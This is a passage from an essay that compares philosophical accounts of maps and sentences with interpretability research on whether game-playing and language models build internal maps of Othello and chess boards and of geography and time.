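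The philosopher John Kulvicki explains the intuition differently. He notes that map markers come in families whose members exclude one another. If blue stands for water, green for land and beige for beach, no spot can have two of these colours, but it can have one of them and a texture that stands for rugged ground. Kulvicki holds that the absence of every marker in a family is itself a predicate, meaning that the place has none of the features those markers stand for. On the Othello map, B and W form a family, and a blank cell represents an empty square.

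Camp finds the idea of families attractive but thinks it doesn't explain why maps work this way and sentences don't. She also doubts that the intuition holds for all maps. If a host sketches the route from a hotel to a party and marks a petrol station just before a crucial turn, her guests won't conclude that it is the only petrol station on the way. This example favours Blumson's explanation, since the sketch is as much a map as a published atlas. Kulvicki's account fits a game board better, because every square must be black, white or empty.

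The choice greatly affects how much a map conveys. With three possible states for each of nine squares, there are 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 arrangements (ignoring whether a real game could reach them). The map above fits only one of these if blank cells stand for empty squares, but it fits 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 if blank cells leave the squares' states unspecified. Researchers who study the Othello network face a similar choice. When a probe classifies a square as empty, the network may have a pattern of activity that stands for emptiness, or it may lack the patterns for black and white.

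### Camp's case against propositional structure

Camp agrees with the other two proposals that simple maps are compositional. For example, fixed rules determine what a seating chart represents from what its markers stand for and where they are. But she denies that the parts of a map combine in the way the parts of a proposition do.

To describe that way, she identifies four features shared by the leading theories of propositional structure, from Gottlob Frege's account of thoughts to Noam Chomsky's account of grammar. Propositional structure is digital because each step of combination takes a small number of separate items, usually one or two. It is general because the same operation can combine a very wide range of items. "Julius Caesar was a prime number" is absurd, but it is still a sentence. It is asymmetrical because the items have different roles, so "Bob loves Mary" differs from "Mary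 loves Bob". It is recursive because the result of one combination can go into another, as when "Bob loves Mary" becomes part of "Sam thinks that Bob loves Mary".

A family tree has most of these features. It links separate people, parents and children have different places in it, and its branches can have further branches. But a shared branching point always stands for common ancestry, so the tree can represent only who is descended from whom. Camp thinks this limit comes from the meaning of the branching itself. She thinks this makes more sense than saying that family trees have the full structure of propositions and their users happen to be interested only in ancestry.

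She argues that maps have a similar limit. A marker can stand for almost anything, and it may even be a word, but putting it on a map always means "X is here". By contrast, applying a predicate to a subject adds very little to what the two parts mean, so people can use predication to talk about any topic. A mapmaker can place a black disc on e4, but no placement of the two Othello markers could represent that this disc is older than the one on d5.

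This limit alone doesn't show that maps lack predicates. If scorekeepers agreed to write only lines such as "e4 is black", their notation would be equally limited, even though each line would be a short sentence. Camp's stronger argument concerns the relations between markers. On Pratt's account, the Othello map is equivalent to a list of five pairs. On the map, the middle B is between the other two. A reader of the list can work out that the black disc on e4 is between two others, but only by inferring it from the coordinates and general facts about how coordinates are related.

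Casati and Varzi come closer to capturing this, because their semantics requires neighbouring regions of the map to stand for neighbouring regions of the world. However, they treat the whole map as a conjunction of its single-colour stages, and a conjunction is true whenever all its parts are. The conjunction would stay the same if the black and white stages were on separate sheets of paper, but only a single sheet shows directly that the white disc on d5 is next to a black one. Camp concludes that a map represents spatial relations by having them, which is also why moving one marker changes its relation to all the others.

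She therefore suggests instead that a map is true if there is a region of the world where the things its markers stand for are arranged as the markers are, in the respects that matter. This also allows for maps that aren't of any particular place. The head of a chain of chemists might draw a plan showing where the toothbrushes and cosmetics should go, and order every branch to follow it. The plan is a complete map that many shops can satisfy, so its regions don't work like names for particular places.

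Camp discusses physical maps and leaves how minds work for another occasion. But she allows that a map in a computer or a brain need not be laid out in space, as long as the relations among its parts behave in the right way.

### Beliefs that are hard to map

Camp's account implies that maps can't represent purely quantificational information, which concerns how many things are of some kind without specifying which or where. Her example is that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun. To put this on a map, the mapmaker has to place such a person at a more or less specific location. To show that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, the mapmaker can put a gun marker with every red-shirt marker and hope the reader assumes that there are no other people in red shirts, but the map still shows where they all are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar difficulty with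 "there are some lakes east of the mountain", which leaves open the lakes' number, shape and exact location.

We can prove this limit for the nine Othello squares by counting. Suppose each cell has at most one marker and a blank cell leaves its square's state unspecified. Each marker then fixes the state of one square and each blank cell allows three states, so the number of arrangements that fit a map is always a power of three. The statement that at least one of the nine squares holds a black disc fits 19,171 arrangements, all except the 512 without a black disc. Since 19,171 isn't a power of three, no map of this kind has that content. The same reasoning rules out "e4 or e5 holds a white disc", which fits 10,935 arrangements, and even "e4 is not black", which fits 13,122. If blank cells stand for empty squares, each map fits exactly one arrangement, so the limits are stricter. Sentences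 with "and", "or" and "not" can pick out any of these sets of arrangements.

This is awkward for Armstrong, who treated beliefs about everything of a kind as dispositions but placed beliefs that something exists on the mental map. Either his mental map can do things that ordinary maps can't, or he has to explain some existence beliefs as dispositions too.

Mapmakers can get around some of the limits by adding markers. Camp suggests that stripes or flashing lights could show that one of two alternatives holds. A conditional could have a solid colour for its "if" part and stripes for its "then" part. On the Othello map, striped white markers on e4 and e5 could mean that at least one of these squares holds a white disc. But if the mapmaker added a second pair of alternatives, she would need a second pattern to show which squares belonged together, whereas a sentence can reuse the word "or" as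 often as needed.

Maps can also have layers of information. Camp describes a map of diseases in which hue shows the most common disease in each area, colour strength shows how frequent it is, and texture shows how reliable the information is. The texture qualifies what the colours represent, so the content has a hierarchy. Camp thinks this hierarchy comes from the meanings of the markers, because reliability has to be the reliability of something. In "Bob loves Mary", by contrast, swapping the names changes the meaning of the sentence without changing the meaning of any word. Camp says she hasn't been able to construct a comparable case with maps, though she grants that she may just lack the imagination. A computer map on which each building opens into a floor plan comes close to nesting, but she finds nothing in maps like the unlimited nesting of clauses.

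In *Lewis's Strawman*, Margolis and Laurence (2002) press Lewis with harder examples, asking what feature of a map could correspond to the belief that it isn't true that either determinism is false or people lack free will. Their other examples are the beliefs that Sam believes that Cathy said that Dave hoped she would win, and that sugar would dissolve if someone put it in this coffee. Ramsey and Armstrong have a reasonable answer to the last, since a person could have a rule for updating her map when sugar goes into coffee. The belief about Sam is much harder for them. Its content is a particular fact, so it should be on the map, but what Cathy said and what Dave hoped need not be true of anything the map shows.

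Other kinds of diagram have different limits. Aguilera (2016), in *Cartographic Systems and Non-Linguistic Inference*, points out that Venn diagrams can represent quantification but are inadequate for disjunction. A mark inside a circle, for example, means that something of that kind exists. She argues that certain maps can support some forms of inference, and she sees no barrier in principle to extending to maps the logical connectives that the philosopher Jan Westerhoff defined for pictures. This would make maps more useful for reasoning, but the added connectives might be the kind of symbol that defenders of inner sentences have in mind.

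### Whether maps and languages differ in kind

Blumson thinks philosophers have exaggerated the contrast between maps and language. He argues that maps can explain the flexibility of thought only because they have the same kind of structure as language, with parts that recur in different combinations and rules that apply repeatedly. He is replying to the argument that maps can explain this flexibility without a language of thought.

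The contour lines on a hiking map are his example of such a rule. Suppose a small circle marks a peak at 500 metres and each line further out is 50 metres lower. The fifth line is then at 500 − 5 × 50 = 250 metres. A reader who knows the peak's height and the rule can interpret any number of lines, including arrangements she has never seen. Camp's account can accommodate this example because repeating the rule only gives the height of the ground at more places. Repeating "Sam thinks that", by contrast, gives a new kind of content, namely thoughts about thoughts.

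Blumson also answers Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's point that a map has no basic pieces. The rules for contour lines apply to medium-sized parts, so they don't need a smallest part. The choice of parts can also seem arbitrary in sentences. W. V. Quine held that there may be no fact about which of two ways of dividing a sentence is right. For example, "John loves Mary" could consist of "John" and "loves Mary", or of "John loves" and "Mary".

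Blumson prefers Gareth Evans's answer, that the right division matches the abilities of the language's users. Evans imagines a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. Its speakers might have twenty abilities, one for each word, or a hundred, one for each sentence. Observers can tell which by checking what speakers learn and lose together. If someone who forgets one name stops understanding all ten sentences that contain it, she probably has an ability for each word. Blumson applies the same test to map readers, and researchers could apply it to a network by damaging part of its activity and checking which predictions fail together.

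Blumson argues that maps already have conjunction and entailment. In Casati and Varzi's semantics, a map of the world is true exactly when its blue and green stages are all true, so it entails each of them. He admits that maps lack negation and disjunction but regards this as an accident of the maps people use. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce devised a system of diagrams in which putting two statements side by side means "and", and drawing a circle around something means "not". These two devices are enough to define every connective of elementary logic. For example, one expresses "P or Q" by circling each statement and then drawing another circle around both.

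Peirce's system shows that logic doesn't require words in a row. Whether it helps the case for maps is less clear, because position in his diagrams doesn't represent location. Moving P to the left of Q changes nothing. If a mapmaker drew one of Peirce's circles around part of a map, the circle would negate what was inside it instead of standing for something at that place. The result would be a map with a logical operator added, a kind of mixture that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues already allow for.

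Blumson accepts that maps resemble what they represent and that sentences generally don't. But he thinks this resemblance explains why people find maps useful, and doesn't give maps a different kind of structure from sentences. He compares it to convention, which explains why a population uses a certain language, though the language would have the same grammar and meanings if its speakers had been born knowing it.

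This argument works best if a representation's structure consists only of its parts and how they determine its truth. Camp also considers how people use and alter representations. The list of pairs and the grid can have the same parts and be true in the same circumstances but differ in format, as the scorekeepers' notebook and grid do.

Kent Johnson (2015) has also questioned whether map-like and language-like structures differ in any important way. Camp can accept some of this doubt, since she doesn't claim a sharp boundary between them. Many ordinary maps contain words, and some linguists hold that sign languages build pictorial elements into their grammar. She thinks it is more useful to ask which features a particular system of representation has and what difference each makes.

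## Board positions recovered from game-playing networks

Experiments since 2022 have shown fairly clearly that the Othello network's activations encode the board position and that the network uses this information. They have shown much less clearly how the codes for different squares are related, which matters most for whether the network has a map.

### The first Othello network

Li and colleagues trained one copy of their network on random games and another on about 140,000 championship games, then checked whether the move each copy ranked highest was legal. The copy trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship copy 5.17%, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games doesn't explain the low error rates, because another copy, trained without any game in which Black opened at c5, one of the four possible openings, had an error rate of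 only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board by training 64 non-linear probes, one for each square. At the seventh of the network's eight layers, the probes misclassified 1.7% of squares. Probes trained the same way on an untrained network misclassified 26.2%. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong about 47% of the time, so even random weights preserve some information about the moves. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% on the trained network, only slightly lower than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board non-linearly.

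They tested their intervention on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. In each case they changed one square in the activations. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared those with the network's N highest-scoring moves and counted every wrongly included or missing move as an error. Without the intervention, the network made an average of 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With it, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

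The unreachable boards give some reason to doubt that a non-linear probe is working out the board from a compressed list of moves. No list of legal moves leads to an unreachable board, so an edit that only changed such a list could not have correctly described one. But after the edit, the network predicted the moves that would be legal on that board, which is hard to explain unless the edit changed something closer to a representation of the squares themselves.

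Some edits also did not last. When Li and colleagues changed the colour of the disc on c4 at the fifth layer, for example, the probe decoded the original colour again at the next layer. The change lasted only when they repeated it at later layers.

### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the earlier linear probes had failed because they used the wrong categories. For the same network, they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. Linear probes trained on these labels were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for those trained on black and white.

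A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. This takes a non-linear probe, since no weighted sum can do it. The earlier result therefore reflected the researchers' choice of labels more than any complexity in how the network encodes the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

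Their probe is a mapping from 512 numbers to 64 × 3 = 192 scores. For each square s and each state c it has a list of 512 weights, w<sub>s,c</sub>. If x is the activation, the score is the weighted sum

score(s, c) = w<sub>s,c</sub> · x,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose that Black has just opened at e3 and turned over the disc on e4. White is about to move, so the black disc on e4 is "yours". The probe's scores for e4 might be 1 for "mine", 6 for "yours" and −4 for "empty" (the numbers here are invented). To turn the disc white, researchers add a multiple of the weights for "e4 is mine" to the activation:

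x′ = x + α w<sub>e4,mine</sub>.

The score for any square and state then changes by α times w<sub>s,c</sub> · w<sub>e4,mine</sub>. If this product is 1 for "e4 is mine", −0.8 for "e4 is yours" and −0.2 for "e4 is empty", setting α to 5 changes the scores to 6, 2 and −5, and the probe's output for e4 becomes "mine". The edit also changes the scores for another square unless all of that square's weight vectors have a dot product of zero with w<sub>e4,mine</sub>.

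The next step is to check whether the network's predictions change. On the real board, White can play d3, f3 or f5. If e4 were white, f3 would no longer capture anything, but c4, e2 and e6 would become legal. A network that still predicted the original three moves would make four errors, by including f3 and omitting the three new moves. No legal game leads to this altered board, because Black's opening move would have captured nothing.

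Nanda and colleagues made edits of this kind at every layer in 1,000 test cases. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. The method works as well as the earlier one and is much simpler, since it adds one fixed list of numbers to the activation instead of repeatedly adjusting it until a non-linear probe gives the desired output.

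They also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted this "flipped" code for a captured disc, the network's predictions moved towards those for a board where the disc hadn't been captured, although less reliably. The average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

However, the network doesn't rely only on the board to predict legal moves. For each position, Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes first read all 64 squares correctly with the layer at which the network's predictions first became correct. From about the thirtieth move, the correct predictions sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may be using a shortcut. But it still uses the board at this stage, since edits after move 30 reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11.

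High probe accuracy can be misleading, because much of an Othello board is predictable without keeping track of captures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the real board with one on which discs never change colour after being placed. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.99, and it closed 92% of the gap between the score available from this simplified board and a perfect score, so the activations contain the effects of nearly all the captures. In the same tests, the network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% after a player had to pass. The list of moves doesn't show passes, and a pass breaks the strict alternation of turns, so the drop is what one would expect if the network identifies each disc's owner partly by counting moves.

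According to Millière and Buckner, shallow Othello networks contain a readable representation of the board that has no causal effect on their predictions, while deeper networks use this representation in their middle layers.

### Comparing networks with one another

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object to relying on probes at all, arguing that a probe can pick up accidental correlations and doesn't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. When trained on all the random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between about 3% and 6% when the models had to predict two moves in a row. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch.

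Yuan and Søgaard tested whether different models represent games in the same way, instead of training probes. They looked for the linear mapping W that makes WF<sub>1</sub> as close as possible to F<sub>2</sub>, where F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> are two models' activations for the same games. They did this once with matched pairs of activations and once without specifying which activations matched. After the mapping, the similarity between models ranged from 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the probes had provided.

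That seems too generous. Two models could agree because both represent the board, the list of moves, or the stage of the game, and the comparison never involves an actual board. The aligned models had also trained on only 20,000 games each. After training on that many random games, the same models still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Models that make so many errors are unlikely to track the board accurately, so their similarity must have come at least partly from something else.

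In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules and compared how the networks represent the board. In one variant of Othello, a move turns over only the outermost two of the discs it traps. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any square next to one of her own discs. When the researchers used probes trained on ordinary Othello to edit a network's representation of the board in the other game, the edits worked nearly as well as those made with probes trained on that game.

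The network therefore seems to use much the same codes for the board whichever rules apply. This fits Ramsey's picture of belief, in which particular facts are on the map and general beliefs are rules for judging new cases, so the rules can change without changing how positions are recorded.

Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe weights for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03. After a single rotation of one set, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled weights treated the same way. They then applied a single rotation to activations from ordinary games partway through the network. At every layer except the last, the network then predicted the right moves for the scrambled version almost perfectly. A rotation preserves all distances and angles,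 so the codes for the squares must have nearly the same relations to one another in both versions.

### Chess

Chess has more kinds of pieces and more complicated rules. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million games between people, written as text and fed in one character at a time. The better network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A chess square can be in thirteen states, so the linear probe produces 64 × 13 = 832 scores. The probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for a probe on an untrained network.

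*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) found that leaving out empty squares and pieces that hadn't moved lowered the score for linear probes on chess networks only from 0.99 to 0.98. This check matters because many chess pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game, which might make the full task too easy. The paper also reports that these probes, like those on the Othello network, work for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black.

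Karvonen deleted the piece that the network was about to move by subtracting its code, such as the one for "my pawn on c2", from the activations. He left the text of the game unchanged and checked whether the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from about 41% to 92%. In his example, it also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's readings. This could happen if the codes for pawns on different squares overlap, since, as in the calculation for e4, an edit doesn't affect another square only if the product of the two codes is zero.

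His networks also encode how skilled the players are. A linear probe could tell strong players from weak ones about 90% of the time, and adding a "high skill" code made the better network win up to 2.6 times as often from positions that began with twenty random moves. So a network can store non-spatial information alongside its representation of the board, whatever format that representation has.

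The main evidence against these findings comes from Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess networks on six sets of games and tested them against an opponent that tried to provoke illegal moves, always choosing the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded against every network, and at least 97% of the time against the twelve trained on random games. Some networks had also been trained to make the board readable by a linear probe, but this barely protected them.

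Another opponent chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the network's predictions depend on what the probe reads, these moves should have caused many illegal replies. Against all twelve networks trained on random games, they caused fewer illegal replies than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board position that probes recover plays no causal role in predicting the next move.

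Balogh and Jelasity's result doesn't directly contradict Karvonen's interventions. Their probes read the last layer, after most of the network's computation, whereas the board was easiest to read at the sixth of eight layers in Karvonen's smaller network. A network could use the board in its middle layers and keep only a poor copy of it at the end. Still, their result shows that finding a readable board in one chess network doesn't justify assuming that another network uses the board it contains. It also shows that a network can be right nearly all the time in ordinary games while its board representation, or its use of that representation, fails in unusual ones.

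### Many local rules

None of these experiments shows how a network computes the board position. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues examined individual neurons in the Othello network. They concluded that it probably updates the board by combining many rules that each concern a few squares, rather than by following a single procedure.

One rule applies when a player has just played a4 and there are discs on b4 and c4. It shifts the readings for b4, c4 and d4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a move at a4 may well have captured the discs beside it. But the rule also applies in some positions where the shift is wrong, and later layers then have to correct it.

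Lin and colleagues found similar rules for choosing legal moves. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs against one of the player's own, and 1,036 such patterns matter on the full board. In layers 4 to 6, neurons tied to a single move detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. But when they switched off these neurons one at a time, the probability of the corresponding move usually fell by only about 1.5%, so the network must have other ways of reaching the same prediction.

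Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to up to four questions, such as whether e2 is "mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares away from the centre, this cut the legal move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. The same drop occurred in only 0.8% of control cases, where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do contribute to the predictions their rules describe, but about half of the layer doesn't fit such simple rules.

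In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell writes that the linear probes of the Othello network impressed her, and impressed her more after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. The local rules then gave her new doubts. She compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by piling circles upon circles, and contrasts it with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. In her view, a good model of the game should be abstract and easy to use, and a collection of rules for particular squares wouldn't carry over to a ten-by-ten board.

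*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) gives a partly different account. Maar found that attention roughly copies each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that turned the disc over. This lets the network correct earlier mistakes. He also expected to find neurons that each turned over discs in one particular line. But when he left only the candidate neurons on, they mostly reproduced the network's captures no better than switching off every neuron did. He calls this "mild evidence" against the local-rules account, because he tested only one kind of rule and couldn't exclude a mistake in his code.

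A reader of the local-rules analysis questioned whether a transformer could compute the board by a simpler method. A person following a game works out each new board from the previous one. A transformer can't do this, because once a layer has computed the board for one move, only later layers can use that board when processing the next move. The network has eight layers and a game can last up to sixty moves, so it has to work out many captures at the same time, using boards that are still partly wrong.

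Results in Walker and Lyons's *Chess-World-Model* (2026) support this explanation. They trained networks to output the complete chess position after every move. At about 3 million and 8 million parameters, transformers did much worse than recurrent networks, which carry a running state from each move to the next. Larger networks of every type did well on games between people, but their performance still differed by type on random games of the same length. So some of the untidiness that Mitchell objects to may come from the transformer's design.

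Her objection also concerns how the network computes the board more than whether it represents one. The rule about a4 works by changing the readings for three squares, and the neurons that detect legal moves respond to the state of the squares. A mapmaker who relied on hundreds of rules of thumb could still produce a map. However, the local rules matter for whether the network uses its representation as a map.

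### A list of squares or a map

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the Othello findings with a story in which someone keeps calling out moves, nearly all of them legal, for a game you are playing. You then find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that shows the exact state of the board. You would naturally conclude that the caller has been keeping track of the game.

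In the story, the seeds already lie in a grid, but in the experiments the researchers arranged the 64 readings into a grid themselves. The readings could therefore come from a list of pairs such as ⟨e4, yours⟩, in which the code for e4 need not have any particular relation to the code for e5.

The network has a map only if the relations among its codes for squares mirror the relations among the squares themselves. Philosophers call this match a structural correspondence. The network must also use the relations among its codes. A scorekeeper who happens to write neighbouring squares on neighbouring lines, but always looks up each square by name, makes no use of the order of the lines.

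There is now reasonable evidence that the codes mirror the board's layout. Li and colleagues plotted their probes' weights in three dimensions, with a dot for each square and lines joining neighbours. The plot for the trained network looked somewhat like a bent grid, but the plot for an untrained network also looked like a jumbled grid, so some of the pattern did not come from training. In the few examples Yuan and Søgaard show, the square whose code is most similar to that of the predicted move is next to it on the board.

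Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, measured the pattern properly. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 unrelated lists of weights. Theirs learns one code r<sub>s</sub> for each of the 64 squares and one code f<sub>c</sub> for each of the three states, and uses the same state codes on every square. It first turns the activation into a grid of numbers B, and then computes

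score(s, c) = r<sub>s</sub><sup>T</sup> B f<sub>c</sub>,

which multiplies each entry of B by the matching entries of the two codes and adds up the results. This probe was 99% accurate with little more than half as many parameters as the ordinary one. Compressing the ordinary probe to the same size by a standard method reduced its accuracy to 85%.

The probe's design does not specify which squares are neighbours. Yet when Lee and colleagues looked for the codes most similar to each square's code, about 60% belonged to adjacent squares, compared with about 11% expected by chance. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their codes were.

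Some of this pattern could come from the game, since neighbouring discs often have the same colour. To check, researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same board positions and retrained the probe. The distances between squares then explained 24% of the variation. When the boards also had random colours, the distances explained 3%. The game therefore accounts for part of the pattern, and the network's activations appear to add a good deal more.

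The codes are also evidence on whether an empty square has its own marker or merely lacks the markers for the two colours. Lee and colleagues found that the codes for the three states differ mainly by two contrasts, empty versus occupied and "mine" versus "yours". Nanda and colleagues found that the code for "empty" points in nearly the opposite direction to what the network's attention records when someone plays on a square. This is close to Kulvicki's view that the absence of every marker in a family is itself a predicate. The network's code for "empty" means roughly "not played", and researchers can add that code to the activations to erase a disc.

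It is much less certain whether the network uses the relations among its square codes. Lee and colleagues changed one or more squares at a time by exchanging one state code for another, and the predicted moves changed almost exactly as they should. But these edits changed what was on the squares and left the relations among them alone. Lee and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the network itself uses separate codes for squares and colours. The rotation experiment by Chawla and colleagues is also inconclusive. A rotation preserves the relations among the codes, but it also keeps every code distinct, so a network that represented the board as a list would pass the test too.

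The local rules suggest that the network mostly doesn't use the relations. The neurons that Lin and colleagues describe are tied to particular squares, whereas a network that read positions off a map could use one test for a trapped line anywhere on the board. A neuron that responds to b4, c4 and d4 doesn't need to detect from their codes that they lie in a row, because training has already tied it to those three squares. Neighbouring squares might then have similar codes only because they often change together.

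A defender of the map reading could reply that the spatial relations are in the rules, much as those among place cells are in how strongly the cells excite one another. The Othello network's rules connect squares that lie in a line, all over the board, and Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani treat the ways one part of a representation constrains another as part of its format. The reply is reasonable, but it makes maps very common. An ordinary program that stores the board as a list also needs a table of which squares lie in a line, so anyone who counts the network's codes and rules together as a map should count the program's list and table as one too.

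Researchers could separate these possibilities by removing from the training data every game with a capture along one diagonal, while keeping games that use its squares in other ways. A network with a general test for trapped lines should still predict captures along that diagonal, while a network with a separate detector for each line should miss them. Removing the games that open at c5 didn't test this, because games with other openings contain captures along the same lines.

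## Maps of places and dates in language models

Keeping track of the board helps a network predict legal Othello moves, but it is less obvious why a model that predicts the next word of a text should keep track of latitudes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world and a timeline in such models.

### Latitude, longitude and year

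Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names and headlines with known positions or dates: places around the world (39,585), in the United States (29,997) and in New York City (19,838); historical figures with their years of death (37,539); songs, films and books (31,321); and newspaper headlines (28,389). They ran each entry through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and saved the activation at its last word or word fragment.

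The Othello probes chose between categories, but these probes output a number. The predicted latitude is a weighted sum w · x of the activation x. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights that minimised

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights),

where the second term discourages the probe from memorising individual names. They scored the probes on names left out of their training, using R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than the average scores below 0.

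| Names | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probes scored higher on larger models for every list, and non-linear probes did little better than linear ones. Adding a request for the location to the prompt made almost no difference, so the model seems to compute a place's approximate location whenever the name appears in its input.

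Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe's high score might not mean the model contains a map. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's latitude from its training labels and assign it to every place there, so the geography would be in the probe rather than the model.

To test whether the model itself has the layout, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then applied them to that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance would give 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error for the largest model from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from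 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark call the results for places and dates weak evidence that the model itself has the layout, because it could also have a hierarchy of categories that cut across countries and decades.

They also intervened on single neurons. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they held a neuron that tracked release dates at a series of fixed values while the model completed statements that a song, film or book "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade for all the works they tried. When they switched off one neuron that tracked location, the model's predictions worsened most in descriptions of climate. Switching off another worsened them most where the next word was "Europe".

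The model therefore uses some information about dates and places. But a neuron that distinguishes the 1960s from the 1980s could equally belong to a system that stores each decade as a separate category. None of these interventions tested whether the model uses the relations between places.

### What word associations can explain

Places in one region share languages, institutions and weather, so their names tend to occur near the same words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how far this alone could explain the probes' success. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers summarising the words it occurs near. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, so no network processed the name.

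On the same places and historical figures, these averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. British spellings such as "learnt" were more strongly associated with eastern places, and "ucla" and "purdue" with western ones. Averages can't distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.90 and 0.82 for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 on the same names. The comparison somewhat favours the article vectors, because they already identify each place. Even so, their median location error was about 2,450 km, compared with 760 km for Llama-2.

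R² is a poor measure of whether a model has a map. Barenholtz calculated that a gazetteer assigning each place the average position of its country would get an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's scores. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

But one of his further tests counts against the pure gazetteer reading. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a place's country could predict and trained new probes on the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probes had probably missed this information about location within countries because nearly all the error they could reduce was between countries. When he also removed what the static word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.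 Llama-2 therefore seems to have some information about where places are within a country that these simple associations don't supply.

When he left out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average. The language models did slightly better when he left out periods of history, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2, but all the static vectors scored below zero.

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered chronological and spatial order from models' output vectors by simple projection, without training a probe. This makes it less likely that probes create the order they find, but it is not evidence against the view that the order comes from word associations.

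Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why such associations produce orderly layouts. Let P<sub>i</sub> be how often word i occurs and P<sub>ij</sub> how often words i and j occur near each other. Their association is approximately

log(P<sub>ij</sub> / (P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>)),

which is positive if they occur together more than chance would predict. Suppose that the association between two months depends only on the gap between them, so that January and March are as closely associated as June and August. In a table of these associations, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. The main patterns in any table of this kind are sine and cosine waves, and word vectors store the strongest patterns. The leading coordinates of month m are therefore proportional to

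(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

which puts the twelve months evenly around a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues proved these results for word vectors and found similar shapes in large language models, including for the 48 contiguous US states.

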